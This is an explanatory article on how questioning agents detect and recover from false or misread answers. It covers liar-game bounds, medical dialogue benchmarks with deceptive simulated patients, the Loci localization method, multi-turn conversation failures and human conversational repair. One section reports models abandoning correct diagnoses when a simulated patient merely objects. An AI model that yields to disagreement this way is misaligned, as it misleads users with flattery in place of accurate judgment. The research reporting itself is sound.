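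If the limit on the share of lies applies after every answer, the liar can't save its lies for an important question. With a limit of 40%, the first two answers must be true, because 40% of two is less than one. The agent can count how many answers each candidate contradicts, drop any candidate whose count exceeds the limit, and repeat each question until one side has no candidates left. This kind of strategy works for any limit below one half.

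### Setting aside contradictory answers

Dhagat and colleagues describe a simple strategy for an agent that adapts when the limit applies to the whole game. The agent keeps a list of trusted answers, each of which places the target in a smaller range than the last:

1. Ask whether the target is in the lower half of the current range. If the answer is "yes", trust it and move to that half.
2. If the answer is "no", ask whether the target is in the upper half. If the answer is "yes", trust it and move there.
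3. If both answers are "no", they contradict the trusted answer that led to the current range. Set aside all three answers and go back to the previous range.
4. Once only one number is left, keep asking about it. If an answer is "no", set it aside along with one earlier "yes".

Suppose the target is 11 and the agent has 12 questions. It asks whether the target is in 1–8 (no), 9–16 (yes), 9–12 (a false "no") and 13–16 (a true "no"). The last three answers contradict each other, because a target in 9–16 must be in one of its halves, so the agent sets them aside and returns to the full range. It keeps the "no" about 1–8, so it only has to ask about 9–16 again. If it gets no more false answers, it reaches 11 at the ninth question and uses the other three to confirm it.

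The agent doesn't have to work out which of the three answers was false. Every set it discards contains at least one lie, so L lies can make it discard at most 3L answers. Each trusted answer costs at most two questions, because the agent may have to ask about both halves. Writing T for the number of trusted answers and ignoring at most one leftover "no",

Q ≤ 2T + 3L.

Since L is at most rQ, this gives

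T ≥ Q(1 − 3r)/2.

The agent needs log₂ N trusted answers to narrow the range to one number, which takes about 2 log₂ N/(1 − 3r) questions, where r is the fraction of answers the liar may falsify. For 16 numbers, that is about 12 questions when r is 10%, 20 at 20%, 80 at 30% and 800 at 33%. At one third, 1 − 3r is zero, and the liar can make the agent discard answers as fast as it collects them by lying once in every three questions. A liar with three candidates in mind can defeat every other strategy at that rate too.

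Random errors are much easier to overcome than deliberate ones because they don't concentrate on the answers that matter most. Suppose the agent asks each of its four questions 101 times, and 40% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are random, the majority answer to a given question is wrong only about 2% of the time. A liar with the same error rate can give 161 false answers. Reversing a majority takes only 51, so the liar can reverse three of the four. An agent facing random errors can therefore succeed at any known error rate below one half, although it always runs a small risk of guessing wrong.

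### When asking again returns the same mistake

Repeating a question can't correct a persistent error, but the seven-question code can correct one because its questions are all different. In general, the agent needs different questions that still distinguish the target from the other candidates.

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (Jia, Navidi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when this is possible. In its model, each candidate's answer to each question is a reliable "yes", a reliable "no", or unreliable, meaning it could be either. Unreliable answers are random, but repeating a question gives the same answer. The agent may eliminate a candidate only when an answer contradicts that candidate's reliable answer.

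The agent can always identify the target if, for every pair of candidates, some question has a reliable "yes" for one and a reliable "no" for the other. Suppose an agent is trying to identify one of three animals:

| Question | Blue whale | Great white shark | Bottlenose dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fish? | unreliable | yes | unreliable |
| Does it breathe air? | yes | no | yes |
| Is it longer than five metres? | yes | unreliable | no |

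The question about air separates the shark from both mammals, and the question about length separates the whale from the dolphin. Together they separate every pair, so the agent can succeed even if the player thinks that a whale is a fish. Without the question about air, the agent couldn't always tell the whale from the shark, because a player thinking of either one might say "yes" to both other questions.

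Even when the condition holds, the agent may need many questions. To be certain of the target, it has to rule out every other candidate with a question that is reliable for that candidate. If there are 100 candidates and each question is reliable for only ten of them, this takes at least ten questions, compared with seven when every answer is reliable. When Jia and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on identifying toxic chemicals, their adaptive method typically used at most 20% more questions than the theoretical minimum.

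These guarantees assume that the agent knows which entries are unreliable and that the unreliable answers are independent. The player who thinks a whale is a fish could break both assumptions. If this player also believes that whales breathe water, they will answer "Does it breathe air?" wrongly for the same reason, and the agent might have listed that question as reliable for whales.

### Patients who invent symptoms

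*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested what happens when false answers support each other. From 107 practice cases of the kind used to examine medical students, the researchers kept the 85 that at least one of five language models could diagnose when the patient cooperated. Each model played a doctor who could question the patient for up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient.

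The patient either cooperated, showed one of ten difficult behaviours, or showed one of six combinations of them. The difficult behaviours included withholding relevant facts and inventing symptoms. Testing all 17 variations with 85 cases and five doctors produced 7,225 conversations.

| Doctor | Turns with a cooperative patient | Correct, cooperative | Correct, facts withheld | Correct, symptoms invented |
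|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

Accuracy fell by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points when patients invented symptoms, and by 5.9 to 14.1 when they withheld facts. Inventing symptoms was the only single behaviour that significantly reduced accuracy for all five models. The doctors still heard most of the true facts. The share of the case's important facts they learned fell by an average of only 6 percentage points when patients invented symptoms, and by about 8 when patients withheld facts.

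Luo and colleagues conclude that longer questioning recovers withheld facts but can't make up for invented ones. When patients withheld facts and also dominated the conversation, the share of important facts gathered fell by 12 to 14 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which asked the most questions, and by 16 to 18 points for Claude and Gemini. False information from patients misled the models playing doctors in 22% to 32% of cases, however many turns the models took.

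The evidence for this contrast is limited because Luo and colleagues compared different models rather than making the same model ask more questions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek also lost less accuracy than Claude and Gemini when symptoms were invented, so longer questioning may have helped a little there too. The patient was instructed to reveal withheld facts if the doctor asked directly and gave reassurance, which made those facts easier to recover. Judges also agreed only moderately on whether false information had caused a wrong diagnosis.

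Two cases show how the right question could still help. In one, the patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but denied real symptoms and invented a headache and a stiff neck. Together with the patient's real fever, these suggested meningitis, which four of the five models diagnosed. The fifth, Claude, asked about medicines, which the invented story didn't cover, learned that the patient was taking haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right.

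In the other case, the patient had a harmless kind of vertigo brought on by moving the head. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only withheld facts or only gave false ones. When the patient did both, four diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain. The patient had exaggerated how long the dizziness lasted and withheld the facts that would have corrected this. The fifth model, Qwen, asked whether the dizziness started after a change of head position, such as rolling over in bed, and made the right diagnosis.

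### Why a consistent story is so damaging

A false story makes an agent overconfident for the same reason as asking one question in different words: the answers share a single cause. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on an illness, and each answer normally has a 10% error rate. But 5% of the people who don't have the illness tell a story that fits it perfectly. After k answers that all point to the illness, the odds in its favour should be

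0.9^k / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^k).

| Answers that point to the illness | Odds if all errors are independent | Odds allowing for a false story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 13.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 14.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1 | 13.1 to 1 |

The third answer adds almost nothing, and the fourth slightly lowers the odds that the patient has the illness, because a patient who had it would have been more likely to make a mistake by then. More questions about the same symptoms can't resolve the doubt. The agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the patient's story, such as a blood test, a medical record or the answer to a question the patient hasn't thought about.

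The results from *MedDialBench* fit this explanation. Patients who occasionally contradicted themselves reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 22.4 for those who invented symptoms. But inventing symptoms was also a more severe distortion, so consistency may not account for the whole difference.

The size of the effect in real consultations is uncertain. A language model wrote the false stories for particular cases, and real patients may seldom mislead so effectively. One model played every patient and behaved the same way throughout each conversation, and the doctors had no access to laboratory tests. All five models are older than the best ones now available. Withholding information may do more harm overall than false stories, because it is so common. Luo and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% to 81% of patients admitted keeping relevant information from a clinician.

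### Other tests with false or unsupported answers

External evidence helps only if the agent asks for it, and false answers can change what it asks for. In *DynamicDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models videos of neurological patients. Each model asked its yes/no questions in one batch, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. The researchers then changed some "yes" answers to "no", or some "no" or "unknown" answers to "yes", but left the test results unchanged.

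Changing 80% of the answers made all five models less accurate. Gemma-4-31B lost 18.3 percentage points and MiniMax-M3 lost 14.1. GPT-5.6-luna ordered 13.2 tests on average instead of 8.5, but its accuracy still fell.

In one case, the patient had a tremor caused by an inherited nerve disease. Changing seven of the 18 answers made it look like a sudden brain illness. The model ordered 14 tests with either set of answers, but with the false ones it replaced a nerve test with brain scans and heart monitoring. Only the nerve test had given a decisive result, and without it the model reached the wrong diagnosis. The models couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment shows how false answers can misdirect an agent but not whether it could have found the mistake by asking more.

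A user can also repeat a false belief without adding any evidence for it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient described a case, then insisted on an incorrect diagnosis over three turns. The patient mentioned no new symptoms, so the models had no medical reason to change their diagnoses. On average, nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it closely resembled the correct one. When the researchers had made up the disease, Gemma-3-27B accepted it in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

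Most of the changes happened after the patient's first objection, so the models weren't simply counting each repetition as new evidence. When the patient expressed doubt without naming another illness, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations. The models seemed to respond to disagreement itself, which makes asking the user to confirm an answer risky. Manoranjan and colleagues tested the models with their reasoning modes turned off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

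Stronger models often seem to recover from an early mistake when later information is true. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the facts of 1,035 cases a few at a time and let them revise their diagnoses. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right one 20% of the time and a right one to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 9.6% and 16%. Fang and colleagues included no false patient answers, so they did not test the main finding of *MedDialBench*.

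Getting that evidence requires good questions as well as more of them. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), 15 models stopped becoming more accurate after about 6 to 12 turns, even though they kept asking relevant questions. Junior doctors were nearly twice as accurate on matched cases and used fewer turns. The models often missed the findings that would have distinguished one illness from another.

### Conditions under which recovery fails

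An agent can't count on recovering from a wrong answer if any of these conditions holds:

- The target is missing from the candidate set, or the agent has given it a probability of exactly zero.
- The agent has too few questions. To be sure of withstanding one lie, it needs at least enough to satisfy N(1 + Q) ≤ 2^Q.
- The answerer can choose which answers to falsify and may falsify too many of them: more than a quarter if the questions are fixed in advance, a third if the agent adapts, or half if the limit applies at every stage.
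- Random errors occur half the time, so the answers carry no information.
- Errors persist, and no available question reliably separates the target from one of the other candidates.
- The same false belief or story affects every answer that could expose it, and the agent has no other source.
- The agent abandons a well-supported conclusion whenever the user objects.

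## Finding and undoing a mistake after a failure

An agent knows something has gone wrong when the user rejects its guess or a new answer leaves no candidates. Working out which earlier answer was false or misread is called error localization.

An agent that makes soft updates needs no special procedure after a failure. It drops the rejected candidate and tries the next most probable one. But many assistants keep a list of firm requirements, such as "departs before 6 p.m.", and act on all of them. When they fail, they have to decide which requirements to trust.

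### The options and their costs

After a failed guess, the assistant can keep all the requirements it has recorded. This takes no extra work at first, but if one of the requirements rules out the target, every later guess will fail too. The assistant can instead restart, which removes the mistake along with everything it understood correctly. The user then has to repeat their answers, and the assistant may misread the same one again.

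The assistant can also deal with answers one at a time. It can check an answer with the user ("You want to leave before six, is that right?"), but this uses a question, which is wasted if the answer was right. It can instead remove the answer without asking, but if the answer was right, the assistant loses information that it may need to ask for again.

Checking and removing answers work well only if the assistant suspects the one that is wrong. Morosini and colleagues developed Loci ("Localization of Corrupted Inferences") to identify that answer.

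### How Loci identifies a suspect

Each candidate implies its own account of what went wrong. If that candidate were the target, the wrong updates would be exactly the ones that exclude it. Loci weighs these accounts against each other:

1. Drop the rejected guess, but bring back every other candidate, including those that earlier answers eliminated.
2. Give each candidate a weight for each update. The weight is 1 − e if the candidate fits the update and e × q if it doesn't. Here e is the assumed error rate, and q is the chance that a mistake would have produced this particular record. A yes/no answer can be wrong in only one way, so q is 1. If a hotel's area has four possible wrong values, q is 1/4.
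3. Multiply each candidate's weights together and by its starting probability, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
4. For each update, add up the probabilities of the candidates it excludes. The total is the probability that the update was wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 apply a soft update retroactively. The totals in step 4 need not sum to 1, because a candidate that contradicts two updates counts towards both. Their sum is the expected number of wrong updates.

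Suppose the agent in the game with 16 numbers gets only the second answer wrong, so it guesses 13 instead of 11 and the user rejects the guess. Its four recorded answers are that the number is above 8, above 12, not above 14 and not above 13.

With an assumed error rate of 10%, a number that contradicts one answer gets nine times the weight of a number that contradicts two. Five numbers (9 to 12, and 14) contradict one answer, and the other ten contradict two, so the total weight is 5 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 55. The second answer excludes 1 to 12, which have a combined weight of 8 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 44, so the probability that it is wrong is 44/55, or 80%.

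| Recorded answer | Numbers it excludes | Numbers that no other answer excludes | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 1–8 | none | 14.5% |
| Above 12 | 1–12 | 9–12 | 80% |
| Not above 14 | 15, 16 | none | 3.6% |
| Not above 13 | 14–16 | 14 | 20% |

The answers' probabilities of being wrong add up to 1.18, so the agent should expect slightly more than one wrong answer. The first answer, that the target is above 8, excludes eight numbers but is unlikely to be wrong, because the second answer, that the target is above 12, supports it. If the target were between 1 and 8, both answers would have to be wrong.

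There is a shortcut if exactly one update is wrong, all candidates start out equally likely, and every update has the same error rate and the same q. Let N_i be the number of candidates that only update i excludes, and N the sum of these counts over all the updates. The probability that update i is the wrong one is then

N_i / N.

This works because each candidate counted contradicts exactly one update, so they all have the same weight. In the example, four numbers contradict only the second answer and one contradicts only the fourth, which gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5.

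How well the method works depends on which questions the agent asked. If it had asked the four questions about halves and blocks, the false second answer would have led it to guess 15. Each answer would then be the only one to rule out a certain number (7, 11, 13 or 16), and all four answers would have the same 29% probability of being wrong. Those questions don't overlap, so no answer supports or undermines another.

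### Keeping, checking or removing

Loci uses two thresholds to decide what to do with the most suspicious update it has not yet dealt with. If the update's probability of being wrong is below the lower threshold, the agent keeps it and resumes the conversation. If the probability is between the thresholds, the agent checks the update with the user. If it is at or above the upper threshold, the agent removes the update without asking. It then moves on to the next most suspicious update.

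With thresholds of 25% and 90%, the agent in the example asks the user again whether the number is above 12. The user says no, so the agent removes the earlier answer. The next suspect answer has a probability of only 20%, so the agent resumes with the numbers 9 to 12 and finds 11 after two more questions. With an upper threshold of 75%, it would have removed the second answer without asking.

The table counts the extra questions, checks and rejected guesses, assuming that the agent makes no further mistakes.

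| Action | If the target is from 9 to 12 | If the target is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 4 | 3 |
| Check the second answer | 3 | 1 |
| Remove the second answer | 2 | 3 |

Checking takes especially few interactions when the target is 14, because once the user confirms the second answer, the fourth must be wrong, and removing it leaves only 14. If exactly one answer was wrong, the target is four times as likely to be from 9 to 12 as to be 14. Under that assumption, removing takes 2.2 interactions on average, checking takes 2.6 and restarting takes 3.8.

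More generally, let c be the probability that an update is wrong and R the number of interactions needed to regain a correct update after removing it. A check always costs 1. Removal costs nothing if the update was wrong and R if it was right, or (1 − c) × R on average. Removing is therefore cheaper than checking when

c > 1 − 1/R.

The agent should remove anything more than 50% likely to be wrong if lost information takes two interactions to regain, or more than 90% likely if it takes ten. Similarly, a check is worthwhile when c is above 1/F, where F is the number of interactions that keeping a wrong update would waste. Morosini and colleagues instead set their thresholds by trial, choosing the pair that worked best on four-fifths of the targets and testing it on the rest.

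### How well it finds planted errors

The first experiment used twenty questions with sets of 21 to 37 animals, foods, objects or places. At each turn, a program had a fixed probability of replacing the correct update with one that excluded the target. At the highest error rate, 50%, the update Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the counting rule. Picking at random found a wrong update 54.9% of the time, because about half of the updates were wrong.

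Loci beat the counting rule only when there were several errors. With exactly one planted error, the counting rule did slightly better (73.7% against 71.9%). When each update had a 10% chance of being wrong, both found a wrong update first in only about half of the failed games.

The 74.4% should also be read with caution because Loci was given the true error rate. With e at 50% and q at 1, every candidate has the same weight, so Loci picks the update that excludes the most candidates as the likely mistake. This may have helped it in the experiment, since the program planted only updates that excluded the target, and an update that excludes many candidates is more likely to exclude the target. When Loci assumed a 10% error rate on the same games, its success rate fell to 64.3%, barely above that of the counting rule.

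### How quickly the agent recovers

The next table shows the average number of extra questions, checks and rejected guesses after the first failure. The first, second and last columns use planted errors. The second has 200 bird species as candidates, and the last uses dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions. In the third, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, made its own errors as it wrote the questions, played the user and worked out which candidates fitted each answer.

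| Method | Twenty questions | Bird species | Free conversation | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check the latest answers first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Check in the order given by the counting rule | 13.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 3.3 |
| Loci, always checking | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Loci, always removing | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Loci with two thresholds | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

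Restarting did so badly in the first two columns because the program kept inserting errors at the same rate, and new attempts often failed too. In the game of twenty questions, restarting took an average of 16 interactions at a 10% error rate and 122 at 50%.

In free conversation, Loci with two thresholds needed about 8 extra interactions, against 20 for the best method that checked answers without Loci. When Loci checked everything, checks made up 90% of the extra interactions. The thresholds saved about seven checks per conversation but added about three questions and rejected guesses. Results were similar with another small model, Qwen3-8B, at 9.9 extra interactions against 20.2 for the counting rule. The assumed error rate made little difference to recovery in free conversation. However, when the simulated user could no longer see the earlier conversation, the two thresholds needed the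 fewest extra interactions in only two of the four subject areas.

Simply removing suspects took the least effort in the task dialogues, but with the bird species it took about ten times as much effort as using thresholds. In a task dialogue, the assistant could easily recover lost information by asking a question such as "Which area?", which always got the right answer, so removing a correct requirement added only about one question. Even restarting took little effort, because users gave requirements in only 2.5 turns on average. With the birds, the agent had to rebuild its knowledge from yes/no questions whose answers it often misrecorded, so each removal risked adding many more questions.

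A travel assistant could therefore drop a doubtful seat preference and ask again later. A doctor who doubts part of a long history should usually check that part rather than drop it, because reconstructing it might take many questions.

### What Loci takes for granted

Loci needs a finite list of candidates that includes the target. If the target is missing, Loci will treat as mistakes whichever updates exclude the best of the wrong candidates. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose candidates during the conversation, but they did not test this. The model would have to include candidates that contradict its own interpretations, since only those can reveal a mistake.

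Loci also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. A traveller who rejects an evening flight may have decided to leave in the morning instead. The assistant would then have understood every answer correctly, and Loci would search for an error that never happened. The researchers cut off each task dialogue before the user changed or withdrew a requirement.

Checks were always reliable in the experiments, which is optimistic because people often answer product questions wrongly. Suppose each check has an independent 10% chance of a wrong reply. If the user confirms an answer that was 80% likely to be wrong, that probability falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the agent should still doubt the answer. If the assistant may have misread a true answer, a stronger model could reread the user's words instead.

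### Why a model struggles to find its own mistakes

A simpler approach is to ask the language model which answer it got wrong. Morosini and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in the free conversations. Given the questions, the answers and the candidates each update had kept, the model ranked the updates by how likely they were to have excluded the target. Recovery took 21.2 interactions when answers were checked in this order, compared with 12.5 in Loci's order. The model's ranking was therefore little better than random order, which had taken 21.9 interactions in the main experiment.

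The researchers suggest that the belief that caused the mistake also affects the diagnosis. A model with the false belief that penguins can fly will eliminate "penguin" when the user says the animal can't fly, and will still judge that step correct when it reviews the conversation. Loci doesn't need any facts about penguins, because it only checks how well each candidate fits the other answers. The researchers did not test whether a stronger model would be better at diagnosing its own mistakes.

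A model may also treat its own statements less critically than the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without reasoning modes reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error appeared to be their own. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap in the open models, so they often had the knowledge to correct the error. But when Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing who appears to have made an error therefore does little to help models catch most natural mistakes.

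Newer models still find it difficult to locate mistakes, even ones they did not make. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the logs of failed tasks and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found it in 43% to 52% of short logs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). The results for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 of these logs, too few to rank the models reliably.

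Small models seem to encode more information about the failing step than their answers show. On the short logs, Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step at most 14% of the time, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it 48% of the time. The classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may partly have learned what failing steps usually look like. *FALAT* (2026) improves localization without reading internal activity, by tracing how steps depend on one another before selecting the likely cause. It found the decisive step in 46.0% of short logs, compared with 37.3% for an earlier specialised method using the same model.

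### Getting lost in a conversation

Language models often make the original mistake by assuming something before the user has said it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In an arithmetic problem about making snowballs, the user first asked "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later said how many he could make in an hour. All the information was true, and by the end the model had enough to solve the problem.

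Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Putting all the pieces into one message kept 95% of the original score, so the rewording was not the main problem. When the pieces arrived separately, the models' best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to propose full solutions too early, guess missing details, and then rely on those solutions when the real details arrived.

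Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, call this reliance contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. They selected problems that a model could usually solve from a single message, collected conversations in which it failed to solve them, and used GPT-4o to classify the causes. In that classification, 70% to 90% of the failures came from the model's earlier replies rather than from a new mistake in the last turn.

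The models also reused their previous reply as much when it was bad as when it was good. Reusing a good reply is useful, but failing to distinguish it from a bad one helps explain why the models recover so poorly. GPT-4o made both judgements, and the models were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying problem is a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of ability. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can misunderstand an incomplete request and then keep that reading when the missing details arrive.

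### Do newer models let go of old information?

The results for newer models depend on how the conversation changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of arithmetic problems when each was given in a single message, and 97% when the user revised two details. It solved 87.5% when the user twice moved from one task to a related one, and 80.5% when a conversation combined two revisions, two task changes and two details supplied late. Straightforward corrections therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, at least in arithmetic, but accuracy fell further when the model had to work out which parts of an earlier task still applied.

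Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, report much larger losses. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, databases and software tool use. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message gave all the details and 55.4% when the details arrived over several turns. In some conversations the user also suggested a change and then rejected it, for example by asking about buying two bags instead of four and then staying with four. Accuracy fell to 47.4% in these conversations, even though the task was the same.

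When a rejected suggestion turned a success into a failure, the final answer contained the rejected detail 59.6% of the time. The models seemed to treat something the user had mentioned as something they wanted. Programming was an exception for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 96% on programming tasks when the task came in one message and at least 85% in every kind of longer conversation.

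The two studies used arithmetic problems from the same source. When the details arrived gradually, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.7% of them, compared with 96% for GPT 5.5 in the similar test by Tack and colleagues. This may be partly because Tack and colleagues held back details for only two later turns, whereas the other study divided up the whole problem. The models were also different. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found differences between models too. After repeated price changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tracked the changes more consistently.

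These findings suggest that checking an answer with the user carries a risk. If an assistant asks "Did you want to leave before six?" and the user says no, the question has still added another mention of the wrong time to the conversation, and the model may use it again. The experiments covered only changes that the user suggested, so it's uncertain how often this happens with an assistant's own checks. If the assistant removes the wrong requirement from its records, as Loci does, the model doesn't have to work out that the requirement no longer applies.

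### Restating the request and retraining the model

An assistant can also restart from the user's messages alone, which discards its earlier conclusions without making the user repeat anything. Laban and colleagues tested a milder version, in which a final message restated everything the user had said but the model could still see its old replies. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it was given the complete instruction. Its old replies may account for some of the remaining gap. Restating the request can't help if the model misreads it the same way again.

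A more lasting remedy is to train models to answer a long conversation as they would answer a single clear message. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* selects conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the information at once. The model writes several final answers to each, and the training rewards the correct ones. A smaller reward goes to answers that the original model would likely have given to the complete request, which steers the new model away from its earlier replies in the conversation.

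In one test, arithmetic problems began with false details that the user then corrected one by one. Training with an extra reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 82.2%, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, reached 83.6%. The extra reward did help when details arrived gradually, where accuracy was 85.7% with it and 80.3% without it. Training on arithmetic alone also raised Qwen3-4B's programming score from 37.0% to 55.2%. After training, the models still reused good replies but copied bad ones less.

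Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, use a related method in which a model with the complete request teaches a copy of itself that sees only the conversation. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their performance when given the whole request in one message. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* adapts this kind of teaching to conversations in which users accept or reject changes. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points across four models, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic problems with a rejected suggestion fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

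All of these methods use the model's answer to a complete request as the standard, so they can teach it to stop relying on a bad early guess but can't correct a factual error it would make in any conversation. For example, a model that wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly would still eliminate the penguin when told that the animal can't fly.

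## How people repair misunderstandings, compared with language models

Loci starts looking for a mistake only after a guess has failed. People in conversation usually deal with a misunderstanding much sooner, often within a turn or two. Conversation analysts, who study recordings and detailed transcripts of everyday talk, call this repair.

### Who signals the problem and who fixes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gives the standard description of repair. A repair starts from a trouble source, the word or phrase that causes the problem. Either the speaker or the hearer then signals the problem, and either one can try to fix it, as these examples from the paper's transcripts show.

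| Who signals | Who fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | "They were gone this year, I mean this quarter." |
| Hearer | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well, he was." |
| Speaker | Hearer | The speaker can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the hearer supplies "Dan Watts". |
| Hearer | Hearer | One person says they were "playing around", and the other changes it to "fooling around". |

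Schegloff and colleagues prefer the word "repair" to "correction" because the trouble isn't always an error. A speaker searching for a name, for example, hasn't said anything wrong. Conversely, people let many obvious mistakes pass. A listener who understands well enough to correct a mistake usually understands well enough to carry on, and mostly does.

Speakers correct themselves much more often than others correct them, partly because they get the first chance. They can stop mid-sentence or add something at the end, while hearers rarely interrupt and often pause briefly before reacting. Even a hearer who knows the right word may only point out the wrong one. In one exchange, Ken mentions a waiter, Al asks "Waiter?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry." Adults seem to correct children more openly. Schegloff and colleagues use examples to explain how repair works, but they don't count how often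 each kind occurs.

### Repair before and after the reply

In second-position repair, the hearer signals a problem in the next turn instead of replying. For example, someone hears "I have to go to Lila's" and asks "Where?"

In third-position repair, the original speaker corrects a misunderstanding after the other person's reply reveals it. For example, a woman called Annie asked a man which places were closed and which were open. When he began pointing some out, she told him, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

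Second-position repair deals with problems the hearer has noticed, while third-position repair can deal with those the hearer has missed, but only if the reply reveals them. Suppose a travel assistant misreads "Not before 6 p.m." as a request for a flight before 6 p.m. If it replies "Window or aisle?", the user can't see the mistake until the assistant proposes the wrong flight. If it replies "A flight before six, then. Window or aisle?", the user can correct it immediately, and the assistant hasn't had to ask an extra question.

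A restatement can also make a misunderstanding worse if it presents the misreading as already settled. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, gives an invented example in which a user refuses to go back to a project's specifications and the model praises the user for deciding to go back to them. Bensen argues that users find this hard to repair because they have to dispute something they supposedly agreed to. The evidence is thin because it comes from Bensen's own working sessions, and only Bensen judged the models' responses.

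### Repair in twelve languages

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied whether people around the world repair conversations in the same way. They compared 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. They filmed families and friends talking informally and searched 48.5 hours of conversation for every case in which someone asked another person for a repair. They found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

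In every language, hearers used the same three main kinds of request, which made up 92% of cases on average:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", leaves the speaker to work out what the problem is.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", points to the part that caused the problem.
- A restricted offer, such as "You mean Robert?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or correct.

The word for an open request sounds similar across languages. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield, 2013) lists 31 languages with a word like "huh?"

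Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that hearers choose the most specific request they can. They estimate that 39% of requests were open when nothing in particular made hearing or attention difficult, compared with 78% when there was background noise and 76% when the hearer was busy with something else. The figure fell to 9% when the trouble source was an answer to a question, presumably because the hearer already knew what kind of reply to expect. If an open request didn't solve the problem, the next request was open only 17% of the time. They couldn't observe what each hearer had understood, so they inferred the preference from these patterns, but the patterns were the same in all 12 languages.

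Requests like "Huh?" are the easiest for the hearer to make, averaging 3.7 written characters compared with 13 for an offer. But they usually make the speaker repeat everything, whereas an offer often needs only a "yeah" in reply. A more specific request therefore takes the hearer more work but reduces the total for the two people. Together, the request and the speaker's reply were about as long as the turn that had caused the trouble.

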